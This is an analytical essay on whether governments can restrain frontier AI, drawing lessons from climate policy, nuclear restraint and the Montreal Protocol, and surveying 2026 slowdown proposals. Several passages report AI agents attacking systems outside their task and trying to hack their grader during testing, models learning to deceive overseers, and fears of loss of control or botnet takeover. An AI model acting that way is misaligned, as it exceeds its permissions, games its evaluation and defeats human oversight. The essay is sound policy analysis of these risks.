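Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, uses climate change as evidence that governments will not restrain AI. It argues that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so. Power has shifted towards companies, which released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models of 2022. Governments could regulate those companies, but most fear driving the industry abroad. An international agreement would remove that fear, but international mechanisms for solving collective action problems work badly, and the essay's main example is the climate crisis.

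The UN climate talks are a fair example of that weakness. But a climate treaty needs most of the world's large economies, whereas companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose AI models, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The US and Chinese governments could therefore do a great deal without the agreement of nearly 200 others, though we can't infer from the climate talks whether they would want to.

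Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make a stronger claim on behalf of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their argument runs like this:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and several people often make the same invention at about the same time, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray did with the telephone.
2. People can give up a technology if a substitute works about as well for a similar price, but not if it offers quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else does.
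3. AI that fully replaces workers will offer such advantages.
4. Somebody will therefore build it, and the only choice is whether to hurry.

Barnett and colleagues discuss energy only to support the second step of their argument. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they still had coal, oil, gas and dams. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else is as powerful and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They don't mention climate change, though it would have helped their case. For most of the twentieth century, nothing could replace oil in transport, and no large country gave it up.

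The weakness in Barnett and colleagues' argument is that they treat a substitute as something a society either has or lacks. Chemical companies had stopped developing substitutes for CFCs by about 1981, and finished developing them only after the Montreal Protocol guaranteed a market. Barnett and colleagues also accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, which is all that many people who want to restrain AI are asking for.

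In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, answers them with the history of renewable energy. He says that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, that some people saw the damage coming, and that governments and investors supported solar and wind power until they could compete. This is an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up a safer technology relative to a more dangerous one. Drago wants similar support for AI that helps people do their jobs, so that it can compete with AI that replaces people.

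Drago also objects that nobody could disprove the Mechanize argument, because its supporters can say that any technology people left unbuilt offered no decisive advantage. They do something similar when they discount human cloning as a counterexample because its benefits would take decades to arrive.

But renewable energy is a weaker example than Drago suggests. He writes that it produces close to half of all electricity, but the world figure for 2025 was 34%. Solar power took about fifty years to become cheap after the oil shock of 1973, and fossil emissions still reached a record in 2025. Governments can clearly speed up a substitute, but this did not hold back fossil fuels. Drago recognises that time is the difficulty, because the long gap between industrialisation and catastrophic warming left time to develop alternatives. AI could put many people out of work before the alternative is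 ready, and they could then no longer afford it.

### Technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and technology, thinks pessimists overlook much of the evidence. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he lists dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, often after others had called them inevitable. The American, British and Soviet governments gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

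Maas argues that such cases are easy to miss because weapons that were never built get much less attention than those that exist. Historians may also assume that a government dropped a project because it would never have worked, even when the reason was a treaty or public pressure.

Many of his examples would still fail the four questions, because nobody was acting on a foreseen harm. English mill owners put off mechanical sawing for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned it. Soviet officials stopped an early computer network, and French hovertrains failed because of conflicts of interest within the state. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are much better evidence. Identifiable governments gave up a weapon that would have made them more powerful, and most have kept to that decision for decades. But nine countries have nuclear weapons, so Barnett and colleagues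 are right that restraint by most countries did not eliminate them.

Maas is cautious about applying any of this to AI. Restraint was easier when a project needed many years before it could make money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public found it repellent. AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it. Coal had the same advantage, since even Newcomen's inefficient engine paid for itself at coal mines.

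### Lessons from energy policy

A 2026 essay in Resources, the magazine of the research group Resources for the Future, treats energy and climate policy as a source of methods. It draws four lessons:

- Governments should act against a catastrophe even if it is unlikely, as Martin Weitzman argued about warming.
- Companies that build data centres should offer jobs and tax revenue to the places around them. Local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of these projects in the United States.
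- If AI produces enormous profits, governments should tax them and put some of the money in a permanent fund, as Norway and Alaska do with oil revenue.
- Governments should prepare for job losses in advance, with measures such as wage insurance, training and wider health coverage.

Only Weitzman's lesson is about preventing a catastrophe. The others are about sharing the gains and losses fairly. That is worth doing, but sharing the gains can also create lock-in. The essay explains that communities support coal, oil and gas production despite the health risks because the industry pays good wages and funds their schools. A national fund financed by AI profits would similarly give every citizen a reason to protect those profits. Norway taxes its own drivers heavily for their emissions but still explores for oil.

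The essay says AI differs from climate change in its timing, because some experts expect catastrophic risks within a few years. It also acknowledges that Congress never adopted many of the policies that energy researchers recommended, including a carbon price.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) is more hopeful. It recommends building organisations and political relationships long before anyone knows the right policy. Its main example is the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, whose details came from groups that had worked on climate policy for years. Such preparation can get a law passed, but it does not protect the law from the next government, and in 2025 Congress cut short many of the act's tax credits.

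### Scientific panels and summits

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, is a common model for a scientific body on AI. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026).

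The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. In September the panel released a shorter brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. The brief says that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. The panel's next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

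*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the panel with the IPCC. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and governments help to choose its questions, review the drafts and approve the summary. The AI panel reports every year, and neither governments nor the UN approves its findings. This makes the panel faster and more independent, but governments may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, so the panel is less independent of industry than of governments.

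Annual reports don't fully solve the problem of speed. Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two chairs, told reporters that the panel includes a finding only when scientists broadly agree on it, according to The National. Yet the panel's preliminary report warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose their chance to act.

A larger difference is that the Montreal Protocol's members could respond to new ozone science by tightening the treaty's limits, while governments have no AI treaty to tighten in response to the panel's reports. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum for discussion. In November a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in such discussions by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).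 The United States and the European Union objected. Russia had drafted the text, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. This may explain some of the opposition, since European governments had supported the panel in February.

A separate group of experts writes the International AI Safety Report, which the British government started. Its first edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributors, and a second followed in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs it, also co-chairs the UN panel. According to the first edition, some experts expected harm on the scale of whole societies within a few years, while others thought it was decades away.

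*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares the AI summits that governments have held since 2023 with the UN climate conferences. At the first of those conferences, in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate binding targets although the science was still unsettled. Perlo wants governments to start drafting a binding AI agreement despite similar uncertainty, so that a text is ready if severe risks appear. The Paris AI summit of February 2025 produced only a weak declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

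Having a text ready is sensible, but the 1995 decision led to the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never joined. Perlo blames negotiators who misjudged what American politicians would accept, and an AI treaty would face the same problem. He also says the comparison has limits, because climate negotiators were not in a race for military advantage, and no two countries produce as large a share of emissions as the United States and China hold of the most advanced computing.

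### What an AI version of Montreal would need

The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging model than Kyoto, and Second Thoughts lists protecting the ozone layer among the efforts worth studying. Frontier AI shares one of Montreal's main advantages, a small number of producers. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

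Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal is a possible counterpart to Montreal's trade ban. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) explains that the name comes from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. However, the combination of trade limits and shared benefits closely resembles Montreal. The proposal would discourage free riding only if the chip-making countries joined.

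The comparison with CFCs fails because limits on AI would cost producers more. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, but AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody has a safer product that would earn them as much. Consumers lost almost nothing when CFCs disappeared, whereas limiting the most capable AI systems might deprive them of some benefits, at least for a time.

### AI companies and oil companies

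In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan under which the US government could block AI models it judged too dangerous. The plan reminded a climate reporter at The New Republic of how oil companies had responded to climate policy. Before the Paris climate conference of 2015, Shell, Saudi Aramco and other oil producers announced their support for an effective agreement, and many backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. Some European companies later made fairly plausible plans to produce less oil and gas, partly because they feared that governments would force them to. Governments never did, and the companies abandoned most of those plans. Throughout this period, oil companies also lobbied against laws they disliked.

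On this view, a company can gain public trust by supporting a rule that it doesn't expect to face. The earlier section on carbon prices described an ExxonMobil lobbyist who said this about a carbon tax. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "safety washing", modelled on "greenwashing", to describe companies advertising their commitment to safety while cutting corners on testing.

The reporter also describes two differences between the AI and oil industries. Amodei may well believe his own warnings, and he and Sam Altman of OpenAI have described the dangers of their products more loudly than almost anyone, which oil executives never did. More importantly, the world does not depend on language models the way it depends on oil. Nearly everyone can remember life before ChatGPT, whereas cutting off oil suddenly is disastrous, as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has shown.

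The climate writer Alex Steffen reached similar conclusions that October in *Is AI digital coal?* (Steffen, 2026). He sees risks that grow quickly and out of sight in both fossil fuels and AI, along with political efforts to deny them. But some people in AI profit from describing the worst outcomes, because a product that could end the world sounds extremely powerful. Steffen asks readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps.

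Second Thoughts interprets the same candour as good news, because few people in the oil industry would admit there was a problem, while many AI developers do and some support action. Both readings are plausible, since a warning can be both sincere and good for business. A better test is whether a company supports a specific limit that would cost it money and that a government is likely to pass. DuPont met most of that test when it endorsed limits on CFCs, partly because they would also bind its competitors, so selfish motives don't make a company's support worthless. But Just Security warns that large AI companies may want regulation that raises costs mainly for smaller rivals, and governments should look closely at any rules the large companies draft.

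### What a historical comparison can prove

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics often say the technologies are too different for such lessons. Hatz replies that many of the works don't depend on a close likeness. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe the rivalry between countries. Others use nuclear history as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy partly because it seemed to preserve America's lead, so rivals would probably reject an AI treaty that seemed to preserve one country's lead. Old proposals can also make ambitious ideas for governing AI seem respectable, since governments once seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

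Close similarity matters much more when people want to copy an institution. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but most of the analyses Hatz reviewed stress the limits of that model. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Governments also created the agency when people still remembered Hiroshima, and they have no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI.

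Hatz notes two limits on all such reasoning. Nobody can rerun history without a particular decision, and nuclear weapons are a single case. Both limits are somewhat less severe for energy history. Dozens of countries have tried to cut emissions in different ways, and comparisons such as Leroutier's study of the British carbon tax give a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without the tax. But those studies measure a policy's effect on coal plants, and even many more of them would not show how a similar policy would affect AI companies.

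How much a comparison can prove also depends on the claim. The phase-out of CFCs disproves the claim that people never restrain a profitable technology, because one clear counterexample is enough. No number of past cases could prove that governments will restrain AI. They could only make it seem more or less likely, depending on how closely AI resembles them in the ways that affected the outcome.

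### Fossil fuels and AI, feature by feature

| | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the harm | About ten years from an emission to most of its warming; centuries for sea level | Some harm already; experts disagree whether the worst is years or decades away, or will never come |
| Number of actors | Nearly 200 governments and billions of users | A few companies, mostly in two countries, and over a billion users |
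| Visibility | Scientists can measure emissions and warming | Data centres are visible, but abilities and risks are hard to measure |
| Substitutes | Clean electricity for much of the total | No safer system that does the same work as cheaply |
| Dependence of the economy | 86% of energy | Much smaller, but growing |
| How the harm grows | Mostly gradually | Gradually for some harms, perhaps suddenly for loss of control |
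| Reversibility | Warming lasts for centuries | People can withdraw a system they control; extinction is permanent |
| Who gives the warnings | Mainly independent scientists, while companies expressed doubt | Company heads and staff as well as independent scientists |

The small number of actors in AI and the economy's limited dependence on it both make control easier, but the second advantage is temporary. People can easily change a technology in its early years, before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, change has become difficult. This is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. Just Security applies it to AI, as do Grey and Segerie. Coal is an extreme example, because whole economies depended on it by the time governments recognised warming as a harm.

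A shorter delay has mixed effects. If the worst harm from AI comes within a few years, the people who enjoy the benefits will also suffer the damage, which removes much of the conflict between generations that makes climate policy difficult. But a shorter delay also gives institutions less time to respond. The Montreal Protocol was fast for a treaty, yet it came 13 years after the first scientific warning, which is a long time given the recent pace of progress in AI.

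Second Thoughts points out that most harms from AI, such as spam and lost jobs, should grow gradually as systems improve, much as each tenth of a degree of warming makes damage a little worse. The exception is the point at which people could lose control of a system, and nobody knows where that point is. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that this uncertainty will make cooperation harder.

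The difference in visibility depends on what inspectors look at. A company's newest system may be unknown outside its offices, and testers may misjudge what it can do. Advanced chips, however, are physical objects with few suppliers. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear inspections, included in Hatz's review, argues that governments could make checks on AI about as manageable as those on nuclear arms if they focus on chips and develop the methods early.

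Insiders also give some of the most frightening warnings about AI. A former Anthropic employee said in September 2026 that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (The Straits Times, 2026). Ressa and other members of the UN panel criticised such language, and Bengio asked for a clear distinction between what scientists know and what they can plausibly extrapolate. One of the critics, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. The public could reasonably trust independent experts and distrust the industry in Exxon's case, but it can't simply do the same with AI, because people from the industry are on both sides of the dispute and some of them sit on the panel.

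### Does cooperation get easier with time?

In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the blogger act65 (2025) argues that AI is a harder collective action problem than climate change. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. The argument uses a game between two rivals, either countries or companies. The table ranks outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for you, your rival and humanity, in that order.

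| | Both hold back | Only you hold back | Only your rival holds back | Neither holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, short term | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 4, 2 | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Climate, long term | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| AGI | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2 | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

In the short term, each of two countries does better by polluting, whatever the other does. Later the damage becomes so bad that both prefer a stable climate to the gains from polluting. Each then does best by holding back, provided the other does too. According to act65, the race to AGI never reaches this stage because the leader's advantage keeps growing, the race may have only one round, and neither side can see how far ahead or how careless the other is. Racing therefore remains each side's best choice.

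For the two players, the AGI row is identical to the short-term climate row. The argument depends entirely on the claim that climate change moves from the first row to the second, and there is little evidence that damage alone causes this. In the version of Barrett's game above, a country that cuts emissions loses 3.5 and gains 1. If the damage from warming doubled, the gain would rise to 2, and a country would still do better by leaving the cuts to others. In the Nottingham experiment, free riders kept free riding even as the losses grew. Cheap solar power, which came from subsidies and competition, has done much more than climate damage to change what countries gain from cutting emissions.

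The AGI row may also be too pessimistic. As act65 recognises, the winner gets the prize only by keeping control of what it builds. Suppose, for illustration, that the ranks were amounts. If your rival holds back and you race, you get 4 if you keep control and 1 if you lose it. With a probability *p* of keeping control,

expected result of racing = 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

If its rival holds back, a government gets 3 from holding back too, so racing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that saw only an even chance of keeping control would expect 2.5 from racing and would prefer to hold back. But if it expected its rival to race, it would race too, because racing would give it 2 and holding back only 1. As in the long-term climate row, both can hold back safely only if each can check on the other.

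This makes evidence about loss of control useful in practice, and act65 lists shared evidence of failures and monitoring of computing power among the things that could change the game. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, published 14 months after the blog post, is an example of such shared evidence. The claim that the race has one round also looks doubtful so far, since companies have released one model after another and rivals have usually caught up. It could still become true if one company got far enough ahead.

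The blog post also gives three reasons why countries managed some cooperation over nuclear weapons, where the stakes were similar. A country could survive a first strike and retaliate, tests were easy to detect, and diplomats had decades to build treaties. None of these conditions clearly holds for AGI. Satellites and chip records might eventually make large training runs easier to detect, but not as easy as an underground nuclear test.

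### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses a simple model to study how much danger the benefits of AI would justify. In the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of use brings a 1% chance of human extinction. A planner decides how many years to use the AI. Jones says the risk figures are made up.

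The planner weighs faster growth against the value of being alive. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so it is worth roughly six years' consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life, in years of consumption < yearly growth ÷ yearly risk

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right side is 10. The left side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner stops when the left side reaches 10.

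How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra goods lose their value, which the elasticity in the Ramsey rule measures. If the elasticity is 1, the planner continues for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is only 5, so the planner never starts.

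A high elasticity therefore has opposite effects in the two debates. It led Nordhaus to recommend smaller sacrifices for the climate than Stern, because future people would be rich and need the money less. In Jones's model, the same assumption leads to more caution, because greater wealth is not worth risking everyone's life.

Jones also calculated the largest one-time risk of extinction that the planner would accept in exchange for AI.

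| Elasticity | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Once the elasticity is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth hardly changes the answer. Medical advances change it a great deal, because longer lives and the risk of death are directly comparable. If AI could double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the planner would risk extinction for it.

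Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. In the case of infinite consumption with an elasticity of 2, it lowers that risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, and raises it from 30% to 91% if they double. The 91% figure is hard to accept. It comes from adding up the extra years of life of everyone who might live, and from treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse because it also ends everything that could have come later.

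The choice between growth and danger was less direct with fossil fuels, because the benefits went mainly to the people who burned them, while most of the damage goes to others. In Jones's model, everyone shares both the growth and the danger, and one planner decides for everyone. A real AI company keeps a much larger share of the gains while everyone faces the risk, so the company has reason to accept more danger than the planner would.

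The model also leaves out the options of waiting for AI to become safer and spending money to make it safer. Jones has since written a paper on how much to spend, which is listed in the slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). The original model's value of life, about $10 million for a 40-year-old American, suggests that the amount could be very large. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 to that person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

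## The attempts of 2026 to slow frontier AI

The planner in Jones's model can stop using AI once the danger outweighs the growth, but nobody has that power over the real industry. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several AI companies said development was moving too fast, but they doubted rivals would follow if one company slowed down.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. The letter did not set a limit or name an inspector. Its signatories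 wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' open letter. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had signed it himself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

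The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main objections. Critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, thought them naive about China, and asked why they needed Washington's help to stop their own work. The last objection is only partly fair. A company can always stop, but if its rivals continue, it loses customers and the danger hardly falls. The letter also did not commit its signatories to anything.

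### Amodei's three steps

In early September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned over AI safety. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Coxon's public statement brought the subject to a much wider audience. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

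The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, nearly the same access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in much the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
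3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but the other two steps depend on those rivals. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead over China during any slowdown by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft, and stopping other companies from training on those models' outputs without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

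Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry had to slow down and said his company would also admit evaluators. A day earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Altman told employees OpenAI was open to slowing but worried that competitors would not coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies before they release anything.

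### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and that China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Altman replied that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States went on denying it chips, so a joint slowdown would have kept China behind. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the American plan for atomic energy in 1946.

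The two governments did agree on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up during a Chinese state visit in September. A hotline doesn't restrict anyone, but it could give each government some evidence about the other's AI failures.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

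The accord asks each company for four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, including whether they hack other systems. A team inside the company tests those controls, an outside auditor assesses them independently, and a committee of the board receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards.

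None of this limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The accord leaves open whether laws might make sense later, but the companies are committed either way, so no signatory can use a rival's failure to comply as an excuse.

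Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, might be able to punish a company that breaks the commitment, because the promises are public. The commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same time. The writer Robert Wright, speaking to the podcaster Liron Shapira, guessed that nothing would come of the investigation and that its purpose was to help Republican candidates in the November elections.

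### Two proposals on 30 November

At the end of November, employees of AI companies were still warning that their newest models were becoming too powerful to control and learning to trick the people overseeing them, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed five principles for an American law. Common Dreams and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them:

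- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a dangerous one.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
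- The authorities could block training or use when a model's abilities passed a set level without safety measures to match.

The law would bind every frontier company in the country, so no company would have to trust its rivals. States could pass stricter rules, and companies would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Amodei also wanted to cut off China's remote access to data centres with advanced chips.

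Anthropic had already begun applying a weaker version to itself. It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Amodei said that the company needed time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend), and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day waiting period, during which staff can still use the new model for safety and security research.

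How much a waiting period slows progress depends on how quickly AI can build its successor. In a simple case, a company uses each model to build the next and does nothing else while it waits. The table shows how many generations of models the company could produce in a year.

| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
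| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

At today's pace, a 14-day wait would make little difference. A 90-day wait would limit companies to about four generations a year, however fast AI development became, but it would not limit how much better each generation could be. Companies could also keep using older models for research during the wait.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They wanted AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first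 threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI argues that common standards would prevent careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the probability the model typically gives to the word that comes next

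A model that gives the correct word a probability of one-quarter, as a geometric mean, has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower one. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculates its figures from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Its proposal also doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei's plan is stronger on all of these points except the level of the limits, which it also leaves open.

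### Whether to pause now

Both companies reject an immediate halt. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. The first reason does not apply to a pause that includes China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei to say whether such a pause would be acceptable, which Amodei's essay leaves unclear.

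Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. He wants to pause algorithmic progress until security is adequate. Algorithmic progress means better ways of training and running models, which produce more capable AI from the same chips. Anthropic's delay resembles this proposal, since the company says it will wait longer if its security is not ready in January. But its smaller-scale research continues, and much algorithmic progress comes from such research.

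Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, thinks a pause now would be too early. Erdil expects AI to take longer to overtake human experts than many others in the field expect.

A rough calculation shows why the expected date matters. Suppose voters and governments will tolerate only one pause. If it comes shortly before AI overtakes human experts, it halves a 10% risk of disaster, and at any other time it achieves nothing. If there is a 20% chance that AI is about to reach that point, pausing now lowers the risk by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 percentage point. Saving the pause for later lowers it by 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4 points. If the chance is 60%, pausing now is better, because it lowers the risk by 3 points rather than 2.

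All of these figures are invented. The case for waiting also depends on people recognising the right moment when it comes, which may be impossible if AI is improving itself quickly. A short pause might make a second one easier by showing that companies can check on each other.

Amodei once had a similar objection to pausing. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about later, dangerous ones, and Amodei compares studying them to researching human psychology with bacteria. Current models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two of studying them. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would know how to use the time, but it does not show that pausing this year is better than pausing later.

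### Voters and investors

A commentator quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) said that American voters sent a message in the midterm elections that they were "unhappy about AI". But people vote on many issues at once, so we can't tell from the result how many of them would give up a better medicine or a cheaper service for slower AI development.

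Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, which makes a law more likely, though Trump could veto it. Stanton reports that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei and have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

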